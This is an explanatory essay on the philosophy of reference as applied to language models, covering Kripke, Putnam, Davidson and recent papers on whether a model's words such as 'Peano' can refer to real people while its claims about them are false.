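# Whether an AI system's concepts can refer to real things while its beliefs about them are false

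## Reference and belief as two different achievements

Reference is the relation between a word or other representation and the thing it is about. The name "Kyoto" refers to a city, and people can use it to say true or false things about that city. Philosophers have argued for more than a century over what makes this possible. More recently, they and computer scientists have asked the same about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous collections of text. A person can talk about something while being badly wrong about it, but it is not obvious whether a language model can, or what that would take.

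*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) discusses a hypothetical model output, "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", which contains an ordinary kind of mistake. Giuseppe Peano was a real mathematician, but Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no consistent list of axioms settles every arithmetical question). The sentence looks false, but whether it is false depends on what "Peano" refers to. If the name referred to nothing, the sentence would not be wrong about anyone. If it referred to whoever proved the theorem, the sentence would be about Gödel, and true. The sentence is false only if "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the one thing it says about him is wrong.

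A word's referent is the thing it refers to. A speaker or system has referential success when its word has a referent and that referent is the intended one, whatever it then claims. Belief is a separate achievement. For a model, the term can mean a state in which it treats a claim as true across tasks, without implying consciousness. The model's stated belief is what it asserts when asked, which can differ from its belief in this sense. For example, a model might answer "Peano" when asked who proved incompleteness, yet correctly place the theorem in a timeline of Gödel's career.

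| Case | Example | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Right referent, true belief | "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", about Gödel | Nothing needs correcting |
| Right referent, false belief | "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", about Peano | A fact about Peano |
| Wrong referent | You ask whether Boris, a mutual friend, likes to party, and get an answer about the former British Prime Minister | Making clear which Boris you meant |
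| No referent | A child explains where Santa Claus lives | Explaining that there is no such person |

The two names in the lower rows come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003). The Boris case is difficult because the answer may be true of the Prime Minister. A listener who mistakes it for an error about the friend, and replies with facts about the friend, gives the other person false beliefs about the Prime Minister.

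### Descriptions and chains

Whether anyone can refer to the right thing while having mostly false beliefs about it depends on what fixes the referent. One answer is the description theory, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell and holds that a term refers to whatever best fits what the speaker believes about it. The theory is appealing because a description seems to settle whom we mean. If you ask me which Boris I mean, I can reply "the former Prime Minister".

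Saul Kripke listed the theory's theses before attacking it in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970. According to the theory, each name corresponds to the family of properties the speaker believes its bearer has. The speaker takes some of these, singly or together, to pick out one individual. If one object has most of the properties, weighted by importance, that object is the referent. If no single object does, the name does not refer.

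On this theory, then, a speaker can be wrong about a thing only up to a point. If the speaker's false beliefs about it outweigh the true ones, the name does not refer to it. The name refers either to something else that fits enough of the beliefs, in which case the speaker was right about that other thing all along, or to nothing. The model's sentence about Peano could be a false statement about Peano only if the model also had enough true beliefs about him for the name to refer to him.

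Most people who have heard of Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In his counterexample to the description theory, Kripke supposes that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Schmidt would then be the one person who fits what ordinary speakers believe about "Gödel", so the description theory implies that they have been talking about Schmidt whenever they used the name. Kripke concludes that they have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

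Kripke pairs this fictional story with a case he took to be real. Many people "know" Peano as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that carry his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote that readers then ignored. Nobody concludes from this that the name "Peano" refers to Dedekind.

A defender of descriptions can instead say that by "Gödel" a speaker means the man to whom most people attribute the theorem. Kripke has two replies. First, most people might have corrected their attribution while one speaker keeps the old belief, and that speaker still has a false belief about the original man. Second, the proposal is circular, because people can attribute a theorem to Gödel only if they already refer to him. Their attributing it therefore cannot be what makes the name refer to him.

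Kripke replaces the vote with a picture that others developed into the causal theory of reference. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, the friends talk to others, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. Someone at the end of the chain who uses the name "Richard Feynman" refers to Feynman, even if all he can say about him is that he was a physicist or something, and even if he doesn't know who the earlier speakers were. Descriptions still have a small role, because they can start a chain. Kripke suggests that Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in other planets' orbits. Not every link in a chain preserves the referent. Someone who names a hedgehog Napoleon got the name through a chain that leads back to the general, but now uses it to refer to the hedgehog. Philosophers have found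 it hard to say exactly which links preserve the referent.

In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues gave experimental subjects a version of the Gödel story and asked whom John, who knows only the standard tale, is "talking about" when he says "Gödel". Heck reports in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition* that 58% of the Western subjects and 29% of the East Asian ones gave Kripke's answer. Philosophers had treated that answer as obvious, so the limited agreement raises doubts about how much the story can support.

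Heck objects that "talking about" has two readings. It can mean the person the name stands for in the speaker's language, which is semantic reference, or the person the speaker has in mind on the occasion, which is speaker's reference. Heck ran a small test to show that people readily hear it the second way. In the test, Grace, aged ten, believes her neighbour Bob's stories about his career in professional baseball. Bob never played, but an elderly woman in the same apartments did, which Grace doesn't know. Asked whom Grace is talking about when she says "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines", 38 of 39 subjects chose Bob, even though the phrase does not literally fit him. This result makes the 2004 subjects' answers poor evidence against Kripke, although it does not tell us how those subjects understood their question.

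Kripke's view also has some support that does not rest on anyone's judgment about a strange story. If a fraud like the one he imagines came to light, people would keep calling the man Gödel but stop calling him the author of the theorem.

### Water, elms and beeches

In the Gödel and Schmidt example, Kripke kept the referent the same and made the beliefs about it false. Hilary Putnam did something like the reverse in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), where he kept the speaker's state of mind the same and changed the referent. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H2O but a substance with a long, complicated formula, which he shortens to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and Twin Earth's English speakers call it "water".

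Putnam then considers 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double, on Twin Earth, may be exact duplicates with the same feelings and thoughts. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" still applies to H2O and his double's applies to XYZ.

Putnam argues that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, so chemistry did not later narrow the word's meaning. His argument rests on how people teach such a word. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", meaning that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this and as most of what the community has been calling water. People have to investigate to find out which liquids are the same, and that may take a long time. An Englishman who called a sample of XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been mistaken, even though no one alive then could have corrected him.

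In Putnam's other example, he says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. His word "elm" still applies to elms, and his word "beech" to beeches. If he pointed at an elm and said "that's a beech", he would be wrong, which would be impossible if his word "beech" covered both trees. The two words apply to different trees because some members of his community can tell the trees apart and everyone else relies on them. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labor, and compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use.

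Reference depends on a speaker's surroundings in Oscar's case, on experts in the elm case, and on history in Kripke's chains. Externalism is the general view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker. The view has gained support, and in the New Statesman (2025) the philosopher Sawyer even says "We're all externalists now", though that is one philosopher's remark and not a survey. Descriptivists do have a reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P. F. Strawson let a speaker rely on descriptions that experts in the group supply. That would account for the elms and Feynman, but speakers may then no longer have any special access to what they themselves are talking about. Water in 1750 seems harder for Strawson to explain, since neither planet had an expert to rely on.

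### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. In training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the token that did come next probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this over a vast amount of text. Developers usually add further training so that the model answers questions and follows instructions.

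That penalty depends on how well the model predicts the training text, not on Peano or on whether the text is true. If the text contains the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the model lowers its penalty by predicting that sentence, even though it is false. Models may still have beliefs, and their words may still have referents, but we can't infer either from the training objective.

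The network turns input into output through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer takes in a list of numbers, combines it with information from earlier positions, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list, or vector, that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. In early layers, the activation at a name may reflect little more than the name. In later layers, it can carry information from the preceding words, such as the fact that the passage is about logic.

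Researchers have two basic ways of examining an activation. They can train a probe, a simple function that predicts some property from the activation, such as whether the person named was a mathematician. If the probe does well on names that were not in its training data, the activation carries that information, though the model might never use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can intervene by changing the activation and observing what changes in the output.

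### Three questions about one sentence

Take the model's sentence about Peano again. Three different questions about it often travel under a single heading such as "grounding" or "understanding".

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and they clarify the question with a contrast based on Putnam. Suppose ants at a picnic happen to crawl in a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and you also get a text message with the same words from Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about Peano, which was false. Luke has told you something false about Peano, but the ants have told you nothing, even though you can read their trail as English. To decide whether a model's output is more like the message or the trail, Mandelkern and Linzen look at the history of the words.

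Whether the model itself refers is a question about speaker's reference, which can differ from what its words refer to. In an example of Kripke's, two men see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. Their word "Jones" names Jones, yet in a sense they are referring to Smith. Words can also refer with no speaker present. The name "Peano" in an encyclopedia refers to Peano, though nobody thinks the paper itself refers to him. To count as a speaker, a model would presumably need something that functions like having a particular person in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside whether the model itself refers.

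Concepts and mental maps may refer to things, as words do, so a model's internal states might too. An activation is a representation if it carries information about something and the system uses it because it carries that information. Suppose a network forecasts tides, and one of its activations varies with the moon's position and shapes the forecast. That activation would be a fair candidate for a state about the moon, even though the network has no word for it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick has argued that researchers should study models' representations to settle whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone. That seems right for internal states, but it is less clear that studying representations would settle what a model's words refer to, if history and experts help determine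 that.

The same survey mentions a 2022 poll in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The poll doesn't show which of these questions they had in mind, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others. The word "Peano" in the output might refer to Peano because of where the word came from, even though the activation behind it doesn't distinguish him from any other Italian mathematician. Similarly, Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms, though nothing in his head distinguishes them from beeches.

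## How a model's words could inherit their referents from text

A language model trained only on text has never encountered a person or an elm, and critics who doubt that its words refer often start from that fact. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus may learn to use "coconut" as they do, but Bender and Koller argue that it would not know what the word means, because it cannot connect the word to coconuts. They were writing about meaning broadly, but the worry extends easily to reference. If a model receives only strings of symbols, and a string does not determine what it stands for, it is hard to see what could connect the "Peano" in its output to Peano.

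### From Luke to the model

Mandelkern and Linzen answer this worry by asking what separates Luke, the logic student who texts a false sentence about Peano, from the ants whose trail happens to spell the same sentence. Knowledge about Peano doesn't seem to explain the difference, because they describe Luke as knowing next to nothing about him. Luke has read one article, which consists of the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He can't tell Peano from Gödel, and his one substantive belief about Peano fits only Gödel.

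Luke does have some trivial beliefs, such as that people around him call Peano "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen argue that his reference doesn't depend on a slightly richer belief, such as that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". They suppose that both Peano and Gödel went by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and only later acquired the names we use. Luke's belief about Peano's contemporaries would then be false, but his word would still refer to Peano.

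The remaining difference between Luke and the ants is that Luke got the name from an article, whose writer got it from other people, and so on back to Peano. Suppose a model trains on the same article and outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". If Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, the model's ignorance can't be what stops its word from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen agree with the sceptic that form does not determine reference, but they deny that a model's input is only form. People used the strings in that input to refer to things, and that history can fix a referent even for a user who has no access to it. Luke, for example, wrongly thinks the history of his word leads back to the person who proved incompleteness.

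The argument removes an objection but doesn't prove that the model's word refers. For the word to refer, its history has to connect it to Peano in the right way, and Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does. As initial evidence, they point out that chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, which makes them look more like members of a speech community than like ants. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to exchange messages, including one about Peano, and most people would presumably accept that he has referred to Peano. This is a good reason to think that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things. It is weaker evidence that models belong to a speech community, because Izzy is a human with wants of his own (another of his messages is "Get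 me out of here!"), and whether models have anything similar is disputed.

Membership in a speech community might also require drawing the right inferences. People who can't tell elms from beeches still know that an elm is a tree, and someone who drew no such conclusions might not be using the word "elm" at all. Mandelkern and Linzen don't think this requirement would exclude models, because models are better placed to learn connections between words than anything else.

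### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag argues that history alone cannot explain what a word refers to. He calls the view that it can, without help from anyone's beliefs or intentions, "naive externalism". Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse that view, but they suggest that a word's history may be enough for a model's words to refer.

Ostertag's argument relies on a theory of explanation. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Suppose John has paresis but José and Maryan don't. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't, provided that they never had untreated syphilis. If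 José had also had untreated syphilis, John's syphilis would not explain why he developed paresis and José didn't.

In Putnam's Twin Earth story, "water" refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. History can explain why our word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because people on Earth have always used it around H2O and never around XYZ. But that history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water anyone has pointed at also contained oxygen.

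Ostertag tries several repairs to naive externalism. Uses of "water" trace back to H2O, but they also trace back to oxygen, as would any ceremony at which someone named the liquid. Appealing to our deference to chemists, who use the word in the presence of H2O, doesn't help either, because oxygen is present then too. A better proposal is that chemists say "water" only around pure samples of H2O and have no such habit with pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is impure. The naive externalist could count only chemists' scientific exchanges, but then has to explain how ordinary speakers defer to exactly those uses without any beliefs or abilities that single them out. Even in scientific exchanges, what chemists count as water varies. Ostertag cites Michael Weisberg's observation that a chemist who wants water for a warm bath will accept the normal mix of isotopes,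 while one running an isotopically sensitive experiment may not.

Someone might reject the theory of explanation and say that we can answer the plain question of why "water" refers to H2O without settling every contrast. Ostertag responds that such an answer no longer seems to be an explanation once we notice that oxygen has the same place in the history.

The difficulty presumably affects names as well. Peano's mother was part of the history of his name, and something has to explain why the name doesn't refer to her. But Ostertag's argument doesn't show that the latest user of a word has to supply the missing element. Luke, for example, does nothing to rule out Peano's mother. When someone teaches "water" by pointing at a glass, as Putnam describes, they mean the liquid and not one of its ingredients. If people's intentions selected a word's referent long ago, a model could inherit the word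 with that referent.

Ostertag's other objection is that a chain of reference, as Kripke described it, requires an intention as well as a causal link. According to Kripke, someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who names a pet Napoleon lacks that intention. If models can't have this intention, the chain ends with the people who wrote the training text. Ostertag agrees that models' words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts that either is the case.

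### Doing without the intention

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection that referring requires an intention that models may lack. They reject the idea that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke's belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, and Luke still refers to Peano. More plausibly, a speaker must intend her word to refer to whatever its history in her community determines. This can't require thinking explicitly about communities, since young children refer to things without doing so. An implicit intention might be enough. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have one, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

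In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that models' words refer even if models have no mental states. His counterpart to Luke is Martha, who has been cut off from the news for years. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can repeat this falsehood about Obama or ask whether he is still alive. Her question is also about Obama, though it doesn't claim anything about him.

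Koch distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People usually say names automatically, without renewing an intention to follow anyone's usage, so he thinks it is enough for later uses that the speaker has not formed an intention to use the name differently. A system without intentions meets that condition trivially. But when someone first learns a name, something has to make their future use continue the existing use. An intention can do this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in a model, because it makes the model use words as its training texts do. Kripke wanted to exclude people who take a name and give it to something else, and developers have built language models not to do this. Koch notes that developers could have built a system that departs from human usage, and that his argument would not apply to it.

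Koch's mechanism explains how usage continues, but it can't fix the referent by itself. Models trained on texts written before modern chemistry, one on Earth's and one on Twin Earth's, could learn identical patterns for "water", so the difference between their referents would have to come from the people who wrote the texts. Koch can accept this because, on his account, the model inherits its referents from those people.

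In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler denies that training passes on reference in this way, arguing that the texts only supply data about the probability of word sequences. What Kant and A. J. Ayer meant, for example, makes no difference to a count of how often "and" occurs in their books. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's description of its own training, which is weak evidence. In the exchanges he reproduces, the chatbot's answers attribute its accuracy on this subject to published documentation, not introspection. Everyone agrees that pretraining rewards prediction, but it is less clear that this breaks the chain between the model's words and their referents. Names on a photocopy still refer, even though the photocopier doesn't treat the page as a set of sentences.

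Wheeler nevertheless thinks that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false, because of what its designers intended. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message is about one of them because of the purposes behind the system. Similarly, a thermostat's display of 70.3 degrees is true if that is the temperature, because its makers designed it to show the temperature. Wheeler borrows Ruth Millikan's term "proper function", which is roughly what a thing is supposed to do, given its origin. Designers built ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers, and he argues that the names it uses refer because it works as they intended. An identical model that came together by accident would not have this function, and its outputs would be neither true nor false.

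The bank's case is easier than the chatbot's because the bank has a record that links each "Samuel" to a customer. A developer's general aim that answers be true doesn't determine which Samuel a particular answer is about. Wheeler's view therefore seems incomplete unless the training text or the conversation also helps determine the referent.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that theories of reference written for humans may not suit AI systems unless philosophers remove what is peculiar to humans. On their revised externalism, a name is associated with a file of information and refers to the dominant causal source of that information, even if the information doesn't fit that source. The system does not need to intend anything for the name to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe and then criticise this proposal in *The Outputs of Large Language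 Models are Meaningless* (2025).

Another way to avoid requiring the intention is to treat a model's output as a kind of copy. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute this approach to a 2025 paper by Pepp and to Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet, because it has the right causal connection to a word that a person wrote. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference.

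Models produce new sentences as well as copying old ones, so Lederman and Mahowald need to explain how the new ones could have derivative meaning. They first consider a program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word may refer, but a string of them means nothing, even if it happens to look like a sentence, because nothing in the process joins the words together. Then they consider a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name at random. Its output, "Plato was born in 1564", is a false sentence about Plato, even if no one has ever thought of it before. The whole sentence is meaningful partly because the program preserves the grammar of the original. For modern models, they suggest that the feature to preserve is intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the text according to the conventions of English.

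The name-swapping program is a useful example because it obviously has no beliefs about Plato. If Lederman and Mahowald are right about it, a system can produce a false statement about someone without having a false belief about him. A false sentence in a model's output is therefore not by itself evidence that the model believes something false.

### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because what a speaker's words mean on an occasion depends on the speaker's intentions and models lack the right kind of intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is, so they naturally take "bat" to mean the sports equipment, and on that reading her sentence is true.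 Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, and they conclude that her intention makes "bat" refer to the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words that don't seem ambiguous. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, so a speaker's intention helps to determine which variety of English she is speaking. In principle, any string of marks could belong to infinitely many languages with different meanings. Something has to tie the string to the conventions of one of them, and they say that the speaker's attitudes do this. These attitudes can be implicit. Sita need not think about the meaning of "bat", as long as her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, explains why she says it.

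Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for several reasons that models lack even implicit intentions. A model's tokens need not match meaningful words, and the number that stands for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The same kind of network can also train on sequences of amino acids, so they see no way for a model to encode the information that its vectors represent language. They conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together.

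The argument about "bat" is the weakest of these. The initial vector is the same for both meanings, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite Andy Coenen and colleagues (2019), who found that an ambiguous word's vectors in BERT, an early language model, can form separate clusters for its different senses. So a model that outputs "Kim won't eat the kiwi" may have an internal state associated with the fruit and not the bird. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, such a state could be part of an implicit intention if it helped to explain the output. The clusters don't show that the state helps to explain the output, or that it is about fruit rather than the contexts in which people write about fruit.

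A reader can also use the context of a sentence to choose between meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this but say the reader then gives the output an "ersatz" meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and its answer mentions a bat, you will assume the word means the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. You may learn something true this way. But on their view, only the reader's interpretation of the model's sentence about Peano is false, not the sentence itself.

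Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a separate objection to Cappelen and Dever. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and a model has a single initial vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what the model associates with the name, a chatbot would seem to refer to him even when it tells a different Muhammad his credit score. This is a serious problem if the dominant source is determined by everything the model associates with the name, but less so if it is determined by the information the model uses in a particular conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that most effects don't represent their causes, so a causal theory has to explain why a model's words would.

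Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against Lederman and Mahowald by imagining a community whose language has all the sentences of English but gives them wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would have the same parameters as a model trained on ours and produce the same outputs. They infer that models respond to the statistics of text and not to its intelligibility. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the outputs have no referents. An externalist would expect the two identical models to inherit different referents from their different communities, just as Oscar and his double do on Earth and Twin Earth.

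### Whether words refer at all

Some linguists and philosophers reject the externalism that most of these arguments share. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy take the internalist view that meaning depends on the mental systems of the people who use a language. They follow P. F. Strawson in saying that people, not words, refer to things. On their account, a text from Luke and an ant trail with the same shape give your language faculty the same data. You interpret Luke's text differently only because you suspect that he had something to communicate.

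They also argue that externalism covers only a small part of language. It is easy to say what a chain of uses of "Peano" leads back to, but much harder for "democracy" or "love". "Here" normally picks out the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is. Tokens also fit badly with the idea that words have histories, since one tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody uses "lessness" as a word. These problems limit any general claim that models' words refer, but names like "Peano" remain the strongest case for it.

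Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that is trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences, and that becomes as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They think it is obvious that nothing about reference would follow from this. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because the accidental trails have no history that leads back to Peano. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer internalism.

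Despite their objections, Baggio and Murphy want to keep checking models' outputs for truth. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano stood for nobody, we couldn't call any of its claims about him true or false. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* something even if neither the model nor its words refer. A model's summary of physics papers would be about electrons because the same text would be about electrons if a person had written it. This gives fact-checkers much the same results as reference would, so "Peano taught in Bologna", Baggio and Murphy's example of a false sentence, can still count as false.

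### New names for new things

If a model's words inherit their referents from text, somebody must already have used those words for those things. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models can also invent names for objects that didn't exist before, which creates what they call the novel reference problem.

Suppose you ask a chatbot to write two short poems and give each a personal name, and it calls one Tamsel. Later in the conversation, it outputs "Tamsel has fourteen lines", although the poem has twelve. This looks like a false statement about the poem, much as the sentence about Peano looked like a false statement about him. But the poem did not exist when the model was trained, so nothing in the training text can connect the name to it. If "Tamsel" appeared in that text, it referred to something else.

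If you started using the name yourself, your intention could give it a referent. That would not explain the model's first use of the name, or a case in which you never reply. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by description, and that users could then adopt it. But his argument that training can replace intention concerns continuing an existing use, and this name had none. Wheeler's view may handle this case better. The designers' purposes might cover new poems, just as the bank's system can send messages about customers who joined after its programmers had left.

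Lederman and Mahowald present the problem as a challenge to "bibliotechnism", their name for the view that models are like libraries or printing presses and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a model had intentions, it could name a poem just as a person does. They argue that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that models have intentions. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and intentions exactly when attributing them explains its behaviour well. Such intentions might also answer Ostertag's objection about preserving reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the name only seems to refer, because readers treat the output as if a person had written it.

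### Which views allow wholly false beliefs

None of these views generally requires a model to have true beliefs about a thing in order to refer to it. They differ over what else a model needs, and in two cases that further condition may limit how much the model can get wrong about a thing and still refer to it.

| View | Could everything the model believes about the referent be false? | Further condition |
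|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, apart from trivial beliefs | Belonging to a speech community, perhaps with an implicit intention to follow its usage |
| Koch | Yes | Training that continues existing usage |
| Lederman and Mahowald's account of copying | Yes, and the model needs no beliefs | A process that keeps the text intelligible; new names need another explanation |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes, if the referent is the main source of the falsehoods | None concerning intentions |
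| Wheeler | Unclear | Designers who succeeded in building a system to give true answers |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Yes for people, but models' words don't refer | Suitable intentions, which they say models lack |
| Baggio and Murphy | The text can be about the thing and false | People refer; words and models don't |

In Luke's case, if the article's writer took a story about Gödel and attached Peano's name to it, the main source of Luke's information is arguably Gödel. Under Cappelen and Dever's condition, a model trained only on that article might then use "Peano" to refer to Gödel, even though the name came from Peano. Wheeler's view has a similar difficulty, because he says ChatGPT treats names rather like descriptions. A model whose only description of Peano was "the person who proved incompleteness" would also refer to Gödel by that name, unless the designers' purposes somehow corrected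 this.

Luke presumably has some true beliefs about Peano, such as that he was a person and a mathematician. Wheeler mentions a more extreme speaker, who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and concludes that Botticelli is a kind of pasta. This speaker can still report that people were talking about Botticelli. Mandelkern and Linzen think that using a name might also require drawing roughly the right inferences from it. If so, a model that made the same mistake and drew inferences from it could fail to refer to the painter.

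## How much false belief reference can survive

All of Luke's substantive beliefs about Peano are false, but he still seems to refer to Peano. The description theory allows less error than that, and we can use invented numbers to work out how much it allows.

### A vote among beliefs

Suppose a speaker has three beliefs that she would express with the name "Peano": that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, that he was born in Italy, and that he taught in Turin. In Kripke's statement of the description theory, some beliefs can count for more than others. She would mention the theorem first, so that belief gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. The score of each candidate for the name's referent is the total weight of the beliefs that are true of him.

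| Belief | Weight | True of Gödel? | True of Peano? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved incompleteness | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Was born in Italy | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Taught in Turin | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The belief that fits Gödel carries more than half the weight, so her name "Peano" refers to Gödel. On this theory, she is right about who proved incompleteness but wrong that he was born in Italy and taught in Turin. Two of her three beliefs about him are false, which the theory allows because it limits the weight of false beliefs rather than their number.

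Small changes in her beliefs or their weights can change whom the name refers to. If the theorem had a weight of 0.4 and the other beliefs 0.3 each, Peano would win by 0.6 to 0.4. If the theorem had a weight of exactly 0.5, the vote would be tied and the name would refer to nobody. The referent would also change if she kept the original weights but learned that Peano invented a simplified form of Latin, and gave that fact a weight of 0.3. Peano would then score 0.7 and Gödel would still score 0.6. Her sentence "Peano proved incompleteness" would go from true to false, although she hadn't changed her mind about the theorem.

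Most philosophers reject these verdicts. If you told the speaker that Gödel proved the theorem, she would probably say that she had been wrong about Peano, not that she had been talking about Gödel. Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt relies on the same reaction. Noonan's *The Problem of Reference Change* discusses a less fanciful example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which all a community believes about Goliath is that he was the Philistine David killed. Some biblical scholars now think that David killed a different Philistine and that a man called Elhanan killed Goliath. If they are right, the description fits David's actual victim, but that doesn't make "Goliath" the victim's name.

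### Descriptions of where a name came from

A defender of the description theory can reply that the table leaves out the speaker's belief that Peano is the person her sources call "Peano". If this belief has a weight of 0.7 and the other three share the remaining 0.3 in the same proportions as before, Peano scores 0.82 and Gödel 0.18. This view is causal descriptivism, which Noonan associates with Frederick Kroon and David Lewis. The referent is still whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs, but one of those beliefs is about the history of the name.

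Kripke's charge of circularity doesn't obviously apply here. The speaker relies on her sources' reference to Peano, and they rely on their own sources, until the chain reaches people who knew him and didn't need to rely on anyone.

Noonan uses such descriptions to argue that the Gödel story isn't a counterexample to the description theory. For the story to work, the speaker must have no belief that fits Gödel. She can't think of him as the man who usually gets the credit, the man her teachers were talking about, or even the man she was talking about yesterday. Noonan thinks that if we take all of this away, nothing makes her word refer to Gödel rather than Schmidt. It seems natural to say that she refers to Gödel because we imagine an ordinary speaker who means to use the name as others in her community do, and such a speaker has plenty of descriptions that fit him.

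This seems right about most adults, but it is less clear that their beliefs about their sources fix the referent. A causal theorist can say that following other people's usage, which young children also do, fixes the referent, and that the belief only describes this practice.

When the causal description has most of the weight, the description theory allows nearly as much error as the causal theory does. A speaker can be wrong about a person's work, birthplace and century and still refer to him. The remaining limit concerns the speaker's sources. If half of them used "Peano" for one man and half for another, no one person would fit the causal description.

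### Davidson's limit

Donald Davidson argued for a different kind of limit, one that applies to a person's beliefs as a whole. He asked how an interpreter could work out what a stranger's words mean without already knowing what the stranger believes. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines that you and a companion watch a ketch sail by, and your companion admires the "yawl". The two kinds of boat differ in the position of the rear mast. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches. If his eyesight is good and he had a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible.

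When a remark sounds false, the speaker may have a mistaken belief or may mean something unexpected. Davidson thought that an interpreter can decide between these only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If a translation made a speaker wrong about nearly everything, that would be a reason to think the translation was bad.

In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Donald Davidson considers the common claim that some ancients believed the earth was flat. We think of the earth as one of several large, solid bodies that circle a hot star. Davidson asks whether we can be certain that an ancient who believed none of this was thinking about the earth. We identify the subject of a false belief by the true beliefs around it. The fewer of those the ancient had, the less reason we have to say that his false belief was about the earth.

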